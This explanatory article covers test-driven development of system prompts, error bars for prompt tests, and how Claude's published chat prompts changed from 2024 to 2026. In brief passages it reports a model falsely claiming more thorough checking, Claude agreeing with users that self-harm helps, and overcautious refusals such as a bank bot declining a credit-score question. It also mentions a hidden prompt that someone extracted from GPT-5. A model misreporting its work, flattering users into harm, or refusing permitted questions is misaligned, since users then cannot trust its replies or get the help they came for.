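# Test-driven development of system prompts

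## What a system prompt is and how tests can guide its writing

A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation with a language model to set the model's default behavior. It may give the model a role (such as a bank's support assistant), a tone, a usual reply length, or facts such as today's date. Users rarely see it. Companies that sell chat assistants write system prompts for their products, and programmers who build on those companies' models write their own.

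Test-driven development of system prompts follows a method familiar to software engineers. The author collects messages on which the model behaves badly, looks for a prompt that fixes them, then searches for messages on which the new prompt makes the model behave worse, and repeats the process. Casual authors skip the search for new problems, but it matters because each sentence in a system prompt applies to every conversation the product has, and its author probably had only three or four in mind.

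### How the text reaches the model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the reply is complete. With each request in a chat, the application sends the system prompt, the conversation so far and the newest message, and a renderer turns them into one long sequence of tokens, with markers for where each message begins and who wrote it. The model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the application has to send the system prompt every time. In a guide to the format its gpt-oss models use, OpenAI gives the example developer instruction "Always respond in riddles". The model then produces every token of every reply with that sentence earlier in the sequence.

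The markers matter because model makers train their models to give some authors more authority than others. The application, not the model, assigns each message its role, according to the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec also renamed the "system" role "developer", so OpenAI's system prompts are also called developer prompts. OpenAI's programming reference defines developer messages as instructions to follow whatever the user writes, and OpenAI ranks platform instructions above developer instructions and developer instructions above user instructions.

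Much of any system prompt is weaker than an order. Most system prompts are for setting default behaviour, which applies unless a user or developer asks for something else. For example, in August 2025 Tommy Hughes extracted a hidden prompt from GPT-5, and the programmer Simon Willison published it. The prompt set the wordiness of answers at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, but only as a default that any user or developer requirement about length would override.

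The probability of a model's reply depends on the tokens that come before it and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. It can be written as P(reply | system prompt, conversation; weights). Editing the system prompt changes part of the text the model conditions on and leaves the weights as they were. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, either by imitation of examples or by reinforcement learning.

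A prompt edit takes effect with the next request, and deleting the added line undoes it. But the line takes up context space and computing time in every request, and it has no effect when a programmer calls the same model with a prompt that lacks it. Fine-tuning requires data and a training run and can't be undone by deleting a sentence, but its effects apply wherever the model is used. Developers therefore often try editing the prompt first. In *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, Breunig (2025) interprets a number of odd lines in the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude chat app as hot-fixes, meant to last only until a more durable remedy was ready.

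A user's own instructions reach the model the same way but affect fewer conversations. Some are part of a single message. Others are saved in a settings box, and the application attaches them to everything that user sends. *Do you even have a system prompt?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this saved text a system prompt too, and urges readers to write one, see what annoys them about the replies, and edit it. This testing method works well for one person, who reads every reply the instructions affect. A developer with a million users reads almost none of the replies, and needs another way to find out how a new line has changed them.

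### The software model

In test-driven development of ordinary software, a programmer writes a small automatic test for behaviour the program does not yet have, watches it fail (red), writes just enough code to make it pass (green), and then tidies the code without changing what it does (refactor). The Clean Code Blog (2014) describes the cycle in much the same way. Kent Beck's *Canon TDD*, a 2023 restatement of the method in Beck's 2002 book, adds two points that people tend to forget: the programmer begins with a list of the situations the new behaviour has to cover, including ways in which it should not break the old behaviour, and each change must pass the new test and all previous tests. The programmer watches the test fail first for the reason Old Dominion University's course slides give for debugging: unless a test reproduces the failure before the fix, the programmer cannot know when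 the failure has gone.

### Askell's four steps

Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who works on Claude's character, applied the idea to system prompts in a post that Willison (2024) reprinted on 10 December 2024. Askell called test-driven development the "boring yet crucial secret" of good system prompts and explained: "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them." The post then breaks this process into four steps.

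The author collects messages to which the model currently replies in a way the author does not want. Each message becomes a test case once the author adds a way to decide whether a reply is acceptable, and a test case is a failure case if the current reply is unacceptable. The check can be a few lines of code (for example, to test whether the reply ends in a question mark), a human reader, or a model judge, which is a second language model that grades the first. Askell's procedure differs from Beck's at this step. Beck considers it a mistake to turn the whole list into tests before making any of them pass, because the first success often changes the programmer's mind about the rest. With prompts, there is a good reason to start from a batch, because a single failure case is too easy to satisfy. If the only bad reply was about the boiling point of ethanol, an instruction about ethanol will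 fix it without fixing the broader problem.

A prompt writer finds a prompt that passes by trying a wording, running the cases, and trying another, because nobody can work out from the wording of a sentence what a model will do with it. web.dev's *Evaluation-driven development*, a guide for web programmers, gives the example of a title generator that keeps producing titles beginning "The Definitive Guide". The guide recommends asking for originality or variety instead of forbidding the phrase, a tempting patch that would fix the cases on hand, because the phrase was one symptom of a general habit.

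*Find messages to which the prompt is misapplied, and fix it.* An instruction is misapplied when the model follows it in situations its author did not mean it for. This step has only a loose counterpart in software, where a function runs when other code calls it. Every line of a system prompt is present for every message, whether the user asks a tax question or wants a bedtime story, and the model has to work out from the wording whether the line applies.

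The LessWrong thread has a good example from a commenter who had started using a personal system prompt after reading the post. The commenter did not quote the prompt, but the results make its general intent clear. Claude would look something up, report a straightforwardly true finding, and then say that one must be critical of such findings and give a bad reason. The commenter then asked for the story of Balaam and Balak, from the Book of Numbers, in which a king hires a prophet to curse the Israelites and the prophet's donkey speaks. Claude told the story but added that, from a rationalist point of view, the talking donkey was hard to believe. The commenter noted that Claude expressed no such doubts about God, angels, prophecy or curses.

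Another participant in *Do you even have a system prompt?* replied that one can always recalibrate the prompt until such errors stop. This is Askell's third step and sound advice, but it leaves out the hard part, which is knowing which inputs to test. Someone checking a request for critical scrutiny would naturally try it on news reports and research summaries, where scrutiny is welcome, and could take a long time to try it on scripture. The first commenter instead decided to delete the prompt.

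The prompt author then adds the messages that exposed the misapplication to the original test set and repeats the process, and the next version of the prompt has to pass the whole set. The larger set also protects against regressions, in which a change makes previously acceptable behaviour unacceptable. Beck's first requirement for any change to a program is that everything that used to work still works, and a prompt author without a stored set of tests cannot check that.

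### Why the tests come first

An author who writes the prompt before the tests will tend to test for what the prompt requests. If the prompt asks for critical scrutiny, for example, the author checks whether the replies are critical and finds that they are. Tests written before the prompt are based on the model's observed failures, so they don't depend on how the prompt is worded.

Writing tests early also makes the author decide what counts as success before becoming attached to a particular wording. Beck warns programmers against copying a program's actual output into the test as the expected answer, since the test then checks nothing. Prompt authors can easily make the same mistake, because a reply that sounds obedient can pass for a better one. A sceptic in the LessWrong thread tried an elaborate "ultra-deep thinking" prompt on OpenAI's o3 model with some mathematical tasks. The answers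 did not improve, but the replies now included false claims of more thorough checking. A test that looked for signs of checking would have passed all those replies, while a test written beforehand with the correct answers would have shown no gain.

A third benefit is that tests can show that some instructions are unnecessary. If the model already passes a test without an instruction, the prompt doesn't need it. Writers can check lines already in the prompt with an ablation, which means removing one line or component and measuring what changes. AI Alliance's *Test-Driven Development*, part of a guide to testing AI applications, reports a small ablation. The prompt told a model to recognise patients' requests for prescription refills and answer them with one fixed sentence, and to answer everything else with another. One version included five sample requests and a shorter version left them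 out. On two small models, the shorter prompt did just as well, with rare exceptions.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the five refill requests in the guide's tests were word for word the five samples in the longer prompt. The tests used those requests and three other messages, each tried with two drug names, for 16 messages in all. The trial does show that the models could handle those phrasings without samples. It would be more useful to know whether samples help with phrasings nobody thought to write down. Finding out would take held-out tests, which the person revising the prompt never sees.

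In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no" and argue against writing tests first. They reason that a language model can fail in endless ways, so an author who writes tests before building anything will write them for imagined failures and waste effort on measures that do not matter. They prefer to read the system's output first and write tests for the errors they find. They allow an exception for constraints known in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor.

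Husain and Shankar's disagreement with Askell is smaller than the headline suggests. Askell's first step asks for messages "where the model fails", and collecting those requires running the model and reading its replies. Her tests therefore come before the prompt but after an observed failure. The objection does have force against her third step, where the author has to imagine situations in which a new line might go wrong before any user has met them. Some of that work will be wasted. The alternative is to let users find the misapplications, which does little harm when the fault is a remark about a donkey but can do serious harm in other cases.

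### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are made up. A company runs a general assistant, and users complain that it ends too many replies with a question. When asked for the boiling point of ethanol, it gives the figure and then asks whether the user is planning an experiment.

The author picks 20 messages from the complaints where the model's reply ended with an unwanted question. A reply passes if it does not end with a question. With no instruction, the model fails all 20, because the author chose them for that failure. The author then writes a blunt rule, "Never end a reply with a question", and 19 of the 20 pass. Many people would stop here and publish the prompt.

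In Askell's third step, the author looks for messages that the model should answer with a question. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant booking on Friday without giving the number of guests, ask to be quizzed on capital cities, or ask for a contract clause "for my country" without naming the country. The author writes 20 of these messages, and a reply passes if it asks what it needs to ask. Before there was any rule, the model passed all 20, as expected of a model that asks too much. Under the blunt rule it passes only 8, because it now guesses the number of guests and recites the capitals instead of asking.

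So the author tries a rule with an explicit condition: "End with a question only if you need the answer to do what the user asked, or if the user wants to be questioned."

| Instruction | Question unwanted (20 cases) | Question needed (20 cases) | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Blunt rule | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Rule with its condition | 18 | 18 | 36 |

The second rule passes one fewer case than the blunt rule on the original complaint and ten more on the other group. Which rule passes more replies overall depends on how often each kind of message turns up. If the pass rates in the table held for the company's real traffic, the blunt rule would pass more whenever fewer than one message in eleven called for a question, because it does five percentage points better on messages that don't need a question and fifty worse on those that do. Most authors would still prefer the conditional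 rule, because an unwanted question irritates the user for a second, while a table booked for the wrong number of people is a much more serious failure. Pass rates don't measure how serious a failure is, so the author has to judge that.

The 20 cases in the second group stay in the set permanently. Some weeks later, the author adds a line asking for shorter replies and runs all 40 cases. If the model now shortens its replies by leaving out the question about the number of guests, cases in the second group will fail, even though the new line doesn't mention questions. Without that group, the author would have checked only reply length and missed the problem.

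Both rules resemble ones in real prompts. One personal prompt shared in the LessWrong thread forbids ending a reply with a question, in almost the same words as the blunt rule. Another permits follow-up questions only where the request is too vague and an answer would clearly help. Anthropic's prompt for Claude 3.7, as quoted by lennxa in *Claude 3.7 System Prompt*, allowed follow-up questions "in more conversational contexts" and at most one per reply.

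### Pass rates and noise

In conventional software, a test that passes today will usually pass tomorrow if nobody changes the code. A language model's replies vary randomly, so the same message under the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. Because a single run is weak evidence about a test case, prompt authors use a pass rate, which is the share of replies that pass across all test cases and repeated runs of each.

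A pass rate from a small test set is a rough measurement. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test cases as a sample from a much larger population of possible messages and gives the usual standard error for pass-or-fail scores, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of independent cases. If 18 of 20 cases pass, the standard error is about 0.067. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from 77% to 103%, even though a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

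The impossible upper end is a sign that the formula does not suit such a small sample. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred cases. In the paper's simulations, such intervals were usually too narrow. Even with 100 cases, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval for 18 out of 20 runs from about 70% to 97%, so the difference between 19 and 18 on the first group in the invented example is not meaningful.

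Running each case several times reduces the variance in test results, but only up to a point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the total variance into two parts, one from the choice of cases, which differ in difficulty, and one from the model's varying answers to the same case. Repeated runs shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of passing a case is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs per case cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. Without new cases, no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

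Repeated runs can also lead to a miscalculated standard error. Twenty cases run five times each make 100 replies, and putting n = 100 into the formula gives a standard error of 0.03. But the five replies to each message are not independent. If every case either always passes or always fails, the extra 80 replies add no information and the standard error is still 0.067. Miller's remedy is to average the runs of each case first and compute the error from the 20 averages. Test cases that are rewordings of one another need similar care. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one. Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

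Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how freely it samples, to get rid of the randomness. Users will get replies at the normal temperature, so the test would measure behaviour they never see. In one of Miller's worked cases, lowering the temperature also triples the minimum variance that averaging can reach.

Comparing two prompts case by case makes smaller differences detectable without running more tests. Both prompts face the same cases, so differences in difficulty largely cancel when the author subtracts one result from the other on each case. In Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the separate averages of two models that score near 50% can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. Pairing the results lowers that to 8, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between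 2 and 4. Wang compared models, but two versions of a prompt on one model should usually be more alike than two models are, which ought to make pairing even more useful.

A second reason to compare prompts case by case, and perhaps the better one for a prompt author, is that different changes can produce the same average. Suppose the old prompt passes 180 of 200 cases and the new one passes 186. Six failures may have become passes with no other changes, or 15 failures may have become passes while 9 passes became failures. If the two prompts were equally good, the probability of six changes all going in the same direction would be about 3%, while a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would occur about 30% of the time. The second outcome also gives the author nine possible regressions to read, and any that persist over repeated runs are candidates for the next round of Askell's third step.

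When a prompt passes every run, p is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which Bowyer and colleagues single out as plainly wrong. A prompt with a true failure rate f passes 50 independent runs with probability (1 − f)^50, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.058. Fifty runs without a failure are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 6%. If all 50 runs used the same message, the bound applies only to that message. A trial the size of the AI Alliance's, with 16 replies and no failures, would be compatible with a failure rate of 17% even if all 16 were independent. To bring the bound below 1%, an author needs 299 runs in a row without a failure.

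## Claude's chat prompt, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, nine months before the post with the four steps, Askell went through the Claude 3 system prompt line by line in a Twitter thread. Willison (2024) reprinted three of its paragraphs, on political opinions and social groups, in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*. Askell traced each one to a fault Anthropic had noticed in the model.

Claude had refused tasks involving right-wing views a little more often than tasks involving left-wing ones, even when both were part of ordinary debate. Anthropic therefore instructed it to help express any view that a significant number of people hold, whether or not it agreed, and then to discuss broader perspectives. Claude was also worse at recognising harmful stereotypes about majority groups, so the line against stereotyping mentions majorities. The political instruction then made Claude too inclined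 to present two sides on questions where one side lay far outside ordinary debate, so Anthropic added a paragraph to stop it from implying that both were reasonable. In the terms of the later method, this paragraph repaired a misapplied instruction.

Another line instructed Claude not to mention the contents of its prompt unless they were relevant. Askell explained that the line was there because Claude kept telling people about its prompt unasked, and that users could easily extract the prompt anyway. Without her explanation, a reader would probably have mistaken the line for a secrecy rule. Most later prompts have come without an explanation.

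### What the published texts record

Anthropic began publishing its chat prompts in August 2024, starting with versions dated 12 July (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). By late July 2026, Anthropic's index page, *System Prompts*, listed 29 dated versions for 17 models. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares a system prompt to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did something very stupid. That would make the prompt a list of old failure cases.

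That explains many lines, but some have other origins. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the tier above its Opus line, with a long new passage against reproducing song lyrics and drawing protected characters. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, doubts that the timing was a coincidence, because the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic broke within days of the change. If Willison is right, Anthropic added the passage because of a lawsuit rather than bad replies.

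The new passage includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a very fast blue hedgehog. The sample reply declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison sent Claude the same request, and Claude offered the axolotl in nearly the same words. That test has the same weakness as the AI Alliance's refill requests. A better test would describe other characters without naming them and include a few requests for ordinary hedgehogs.

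### The rule against bullet points

Anthropic's documentation prints the prompts in English even on translated pages, so their wording is easy to compare. In April 2026 the Opus 4.7 prompt, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, had six paragraphs on formatting, most of them discouraging lists. The Fable 5 prompt of 9 June, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), had four. Claude could use lists if the user asked or if the content had so many parts that lists were "essential for clarity". But it had to write reports, technical documentation and explanations in prose, without bullets or numbered lists, unless the user asked for a list or ranking. These rules conflict in cases such as directions for installing a printer, which are technical documentation but clearly call for numbered steps.

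Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, partly blames the rule discouraging bullets for the prose of Fable 5 and Opus 5, which packs curt points into dense paragraphs, like bulleted lists with the bullets taken out. Breunig complains that Anthropic never gave a reason for the rule. The Fable 5 prompt did give a reason for avoiding bullets in refusals (the extra care softens the blow), but none for the general rule. A model told only to avoid bullets can comply by deleting the bullet marks and leaving the list as it was.

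Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lets Claude use lists wherever they "help with clarity" and drops the paragraph on reports and documentation. It adds an exception for friendly, personal and emotional chats, where Claude should use no formatting because formatting makes the tone more formal and professional. That reason helps test writers as well as the model. A user whose dog has just died should get plain paragraphs, and a user comparing four phone contracts should probably get a list. Test writers would have to think harder about a user who is upset about a phone contract, since both rules could apply.

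Anthropic also restored an instruction for Claude to leave out formatting whenever the user asks. The instruction was in the Opus 4.7 prompt but not in Fable 5's. The published texts give no reason for the change. Perhaps someone shortening the prompt cut the instruction because it seemed obvious, then found that Claude needed it.

Breunig's explanation may not hold for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has three versions, and the earliest, from 24 July, already contains the permissive sentence about lists that Fable 5.1 received in September. If Opus 5 writes the same dense prose without the ban, the ban can't be the cause, although training under earlier versions of the rule might be. By 30 October Anthropic had added an instruction to write plainly and to prefer short, direct sentences to "compressed or clever phrasing", which suggests that Opus 5 still wrote in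 a compressed style without the ban.

Breunig argues from reading the prompt and the replies, which is a good way to find a hypothesis. An ablation could settle the question for Fable 5. The model would answer the same few hundred questions with and without the formatting section, and readers who don't know which is which would judge the paragraphs.

### The ban on "honestly"

Five instructions appear and disappear between April and November 2026, which shows how uneven the record is. Opus and Fable are separate lines of models, so the columns do not form a single history.

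| Instruction | Opus 4.7, April | Fable 5, June | Opus 5, July | Fable 5.1, September | Opus 5, October and November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write reports and explanations without lists unless asked | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid reflective listening that amplifies distress | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
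| Avoid safety assessment questions in a suspected crisis | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Do not encourage over-reliance or continued engagement | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Anthropic says it banned the three words because Claude is honest by default and such modifiers sound disingenuous. Breunig, who compared the Opus prompts from 4.6 to 5, counts "honestly", "straightforward" and "actually" as regressions in training. For Fable 5.1, Breunig guesses that the overuse was hard to train out or that someone filed the bug too late.

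The ban in the Fable 5.1 prompt matches the July prompt for Opus 5 word for word, as do the sentence permitting lists and the instruction to keep replies brief. Anthropic may simply have copied a block of style instructions from one prompt to the next, in which case the ban is not evidence of a new failure in Fable 5.1.

A ban on three words is easy to test, since a few lines of code can search the replies for them. But a model can obey the ban and keep the habit behind it. By 30 October the Opus 5 prompt also listed "honest caveat" among the stock phrases to avoid, which suggests that the model still advertised its honesty in other words. A search for the original three words would have missed those phrases.

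Claude could also misapply the ban. A user might ask it to proofread an essay that contains "honestly", or to translate a French letter that contains "honnêtement". If Claude removed the word without telling the user, it would be following the instruction but doing the task badly.

### Self-harm and distress

Anthropic has given its reason for the lines about self-harm. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company's published report on its tests of the new model, describes some regressions in how the model responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in some areas of child safety. The company says that updates to the chat prompt largely dealt with these problems, and that it was working on them in training for future releases.

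The wording of the prompts fits this account. The Opus 4.7 prompt ruled out coping techniques for self-harm that rely on pain, discomfort or sensory shock. The Fable 5 prompt extended the rule to techniques that imitate the act or appearance of an injury, and said that these substitutes reinforce the pattern. The July prompt for Opus 5, published six weeks later, kept the narrower rule. Anthropic evidently adjusts these lines for each model, and it gave the longer version to Fable 5, the model with the measured regression.

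Three months later, the Fable 5.1 prompt still had the longer rule, along with a new one against telling people that self-harm works or helps, "even when they say so themselves". Breunig guesses that the model's trained tendency to please users was interfering with its safety training. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but the quoted clause suggests that the model had been agreeing with users who said self-harm helps.

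Anthropic has good reason to keep safety lines longer than rules about style. Dropping the ban on the word "honestly" too early would irritate some users for a few weeks, but dropping a self-harm line because training has fixed 98% of the cases could lead to serious harm in the other 2%. The fact that a safety line is still in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the current model needs it.

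Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic also deleted a paragraph meant to prevent over-reliance on Claude. The paragraph barred Claude from thanking people merely for reaching out, asking them to keep talking, or repeating its willingness to continue. Breunig would like to see the data behind the deletion, and suggests the paragraph at best led to abrupt endings and at worst reduced use of the product.

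Anthropic may have deleted the paragraph for commercial reasons, but two details make the deletion less dramatic. The paragraph was absent from the Opus 4.7 prompt in April and from every version of the Opus 5 prompt, so Anthropic was already running popular models without it. The prompts of both Fable models also still include a line instructing Claude to respect a user's wish to end the conversation and not try to draw out another turn. The deleted paragraph mattered most for users who show no wish to leave, such as someone lonely who comes back every night, so tests of the deletion should concentrate on them.

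Two other wellbeing lines were missing from Opus 5's prompt in July but were back by 30 October. One warns against reflective listening (repeating a person's feelings back to them) that amplifies distress, and the other tells Claude not to ask safety assessment questions when it suspects a crisis. Anthropic says each model ID since the 4.6 generation refers to a single fixed snapshot, so the weights of Opus 5 should not have changed in between, and new training is unlikely to have introduced a fault that the lines were needed to fix. Either Anthropic discovered after July that Opus 5 needed the lines, or it changed its mind about what a good reply looks like.

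### Measurements with and without the prompt

In December 2025 Anthropic described tests of how Claude responds to single messages about suicide and self-harm. The company wrote three kinds of synthetic messages: clearly concerning, such as a person in crisis asking for methods; benign, such as questions about prevention research; and ambiguous, such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. It ran them without the chat prompt to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. That is the right design for judging training, but a prompt author also needs to run the same messages with the prompt in place.

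Anthropic's 2026 system cards include that comparison for harmful requests. In July, Anthropic reported that the safety instructions in the chat prompt improved how Opus 5 handled these requests, in both single messages and longer conversations, compared with the same model used through the API without a prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reported that the underlying model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The chat prompt improved its handling of both single requests and longer conversations.

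These results are good evidence that the prompt as a whole helps with harmful requests. They cannot show which lines help, because a prompt with ten useful safety lines and one damaging line could still do better than no prompt. A safety line is also likely to do its damage in replies to harmless messages. For example, all the 2026 prompts in the table advise saying less and giving shorter replies when a conversation feels risky or off. This is sensible when someone wants help with a weapon, but a conversation with a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets also feels risky, and a short reply could leave out what the parent needs to know.

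Changes in the grading can also distort these comparisons. *Section 8*, part of a third-party digest of the system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a 94% rate of appropriate replies in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 64% for Opus 4.6. The digest attributes the improvement to updated graders, which began checking for things like referral to crisis services, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point gain reflects better replies. A prompt author who changes the prompt and the model judge in the same week will have the same problem, and should regrade the old replies with the new judge.

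In November 2025, Anthropic introduced a test of political even-handedness that uses pairs of requests. One request might ask for an essay supporting a left-wing policy and the other for an essay supporting its right-wing counterpart. A model judge then compares the quality of the two replies. This would have caught the fault that Askell described in 2024, which can't be seen in either reply alone. *Section 8* reports a score of 94.5% for Mythos Preview. A single score does not separate the prompt's effect from training's, so the pairs have to be run with and without the prompt.

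### How lines leave the prompt and return

Breunig's account of how Anthropic uses these lines comes from a 2025 comparison of the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The earlier prompt had instructions to avoid well-known traps by counting the letters in a word one at a time and quoting every premise of a familiar puzzle in case someone had altered it. It also had a line against hackneyed imagery in poems. The Claude 4 prompt had none of these. Breunig asked the new model how many R's there are in "strawberry", got a correct answer, and concluded that reinforcement learning had almost certainly replaced the deleted lines.

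The cycle starts when users or testers notice a fault after training has finished. The company adds a line to the prompt and collects training data for the next model. If the next model behaves well without the line, the company can drop it. The new model also has its own faults, so the company adds new lines. Claude 4's prompt had a new rule against opening a reply with praise for the user's question. By April 2026, the prompt for Opus 4.7 no longer had that rule.

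The system card for Fable 5 confirms part of this account, since Anthropic describes a prompt fix for self-harm replies with a training fix to follow. Breunig's evidence that training then absorbs such fixes is weaker. The "strawberry" question was so well known online that a model could learn the answer without getting better at counting. Testing the new model with and without the prompt line, on the line's original test cases and some held-out ones, would provide better evidence.

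Some instructions do not fit the cycle. In the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026, Anthropic still tells Claude to present opposing perspectives after making a political case, and still warns it against stereotypes of majority groups. Both instructions closely resemble lines in the Claude 3 prompt. The political part has grown to nine paragraphs. The newest, added around the US midterm elections, covers how to help someone decide how to vote. After two and a half years of training, Anthropic still considers these instructions necessary. Perhaps they state a policy that the company wants to be able to change quickly.

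A new model can also allow a simpler instruction. Breunig worked from a leaked copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt that includes sections Anthropic does not publish. In one of them, a detailed scale for web searches (one tool call for a simple fact, five to ten for deeper research) has been replaced by an instruction to use as many calls as needed "and no more". A rule about storing users' financial details became more detailed instead, and now lists exceptions that let Claude store rent payments, budgets and savings goals but not balances or debts. Such specific exceptions suggest that Claude had been applying the old rule to harmless details that users wanted it to remember.

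A developer that drops a line from the prompt should still keep its test cases, because faults can return. The next model may need the line about "honestly" even if the current one doesn't, and the messages that led a model to use the word are useful for testing both.

The published prompts do not apply to Anthropic's API. When Anthropic largely fixed Fable 5's replies about self-harm by editing the chat prompt, a company running a companionship app on Fable 5 therefore still had the old behaviour unless it wrote and tested its own instructions.

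Such a company can copy Anthropic's wording but not most of the tests, which Anthropic has not published. The published wording is also incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, its answer included detailed rules that are not in the public text. According to that answer, the rules came from extra blocks that the app adds depending on which features are on. A leaked prompt from 2025 had 16,739 words by Breunig's count, nearly 80% of them about tools. Outsiders can still run useful ablations by sending the published text through the API and removing one line at a time. They will have to write their own test messages, and may well miss the ones that led Anthropic to add each line.

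## Growing a test set alongside the prompt: a study of content moderation

Anthropic can draw test messages from the complaints of a very large number of users, but a small team writing its first prompt has to make them up, and tends to think of the same situations it had in mind when writing the prompt. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a tool for such teams. A language model proposes messages that the current prompt will probably handle badly, the prompt's writer judges the replies, and both the prompt and the test set are developed from those judgements. Lee and Kahng tried the tool on content moderation, where the prompt tells a model which user comments a website should allow.

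Moderation suits the method because the right decision depends on the site. The managers of a student forum may want to keep an angry post about the canteen's soup but delete one that insults the cook. Usually nobody has written such a policy down in detail, so the team has no specification to write tests from, and an automatic prompt optimizer would have no objective to optimize.

### Quick impressions and monthly scores

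Before designing the tool, Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners in South Korea for an hour each. Their products included a banking chatbot, a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries, and a summariser for call-centre conversations. Most preferred prompting to fine-tuning because it was faster and cheaper. One had considered adding filters against attacks, but they would have slowed every reply, so the team wrote its guardrails into the system prompt. The practitioners also found the models capable enough, but the models lacked information about local rules, such as a client's ban on mentioning competitors, which a sentence in the prompt can supply.

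The practitioners tested their prompts in two ways. Day to day, they changed a line, read a few replies and judged the change by feel. At one company, three developers spent an hour or two sending about 100 queries and checking the logs, then adopted the prompt because the results looked good. When a client or manager wanted numbers, the team put together a test set, labelled every reply by hand and calculated a score. One practitioner could get people to do this only about once a month. Another said that after two months of adjusting prompts, "at some point we just had to settle".

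A hundred queries is a respectable test. If all 100 replies are good and the queries resemble real traffic, the failure rate is probably below 3%. But a team that doesn't save the queries can't rerun them after the next edit. The practitioners' collections were often just lists of examples in a shared document.

Five interviews is a small sample, but larger studies found much the same. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models and found wide use of "vibe checks", their term for judging a few outputs by feel. They also cite a Microsoft study with 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6% of their testing effort on manual work and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

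The gap in the title of van der Maden and colleagues is a separate difficulty, which is that some teams had good data on failures but could not act on it because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model was at fault. If a bank's chatbot quotes an old interest rate because the search found an old leaflet, no instruction about accuracy will fix it. Lee and Kahng avoid this problem by choosing a task with no document search, where the model sees only the instruction and the comment.

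### From one refusal to a general rule

Lee and Kahng use the example of a bank's support chatbot, prompted to answer questions about finance and politely redirect everything else, to explain their procedure.

The tool first generates inputs that are likely to be hard under the current prompt. One asks how to manage a credit score while preparing job applications. The chatbot refuses to answer on the grounds that the question is about employment.

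The author marks the refusal as incorrect and gives a reason, either picking one of two that the tool suggests or writing another. Here the reason is that the bot should answer questions about credit scores even when the customer mentions a job or some other life event. Having to give a reason makes the author decide how general the complaint is. Without one, marking the reply as wrong would justify only an instruction about job applications.

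Next, the tool writes three similar inputs that keep the trigger named in the reason but change the rest, and the author labels the bot's replies. Lee and Kahng call this neighbourhood probing. If the bot also refuses to discuss credit scores with someone who is renting a flat, the fault is as broad as the author thought. If it answers all three correctly, the reason was probably too broad, and the author can narrow it.

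The tool then proposes a new line for the prompt, based on the failed case, the reason and the three labels. The author can accept, edit or reject it. Finally, the tool adds the original case and its neighbours to the test set, runs the new prompt on every stored case, and shows the old and new replies side by side. A model judge gives each new reply a provisional label, which the author can change.

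This is close to Askell's procedure, with a machine helping at each step, but the probing covers only half of what Askell asks for. The model's instruction is to check whether the failure recurs "without widening scope", so all three neighbours are cases where the new rule should apply. Askell's third step is to look for cases where it should not. For example, a rule that the bot must always answer questions about credit scores could lead it to write a whole job application for a customer who wants to explain a poor score to an employer, which is outside the bank's business. The author may still find that case, since the next cycle generates hard inputs for the revised prompt, but asking for three inputs on each side of the boundary every time would be safer.

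### Simulated moderators

To test the tool without people, Lee and Kahng wrote four artificial moderators with fixed policies. One rejects any comment with profanity or insults. Another allows slang and a harsh tone but rejects threats and extreme hate speech. A third checks for fairness to individuals and groups, and a fourth checks whether complaints contain information. Each follows if-then rules over 24 categories, such as how strong the language is and whom the comment criticises. A language model sorts comments into the categories, and it matched human labels 89% of the time. The rules then determine the verdicts, so no language model is needed to grade the tool's work.

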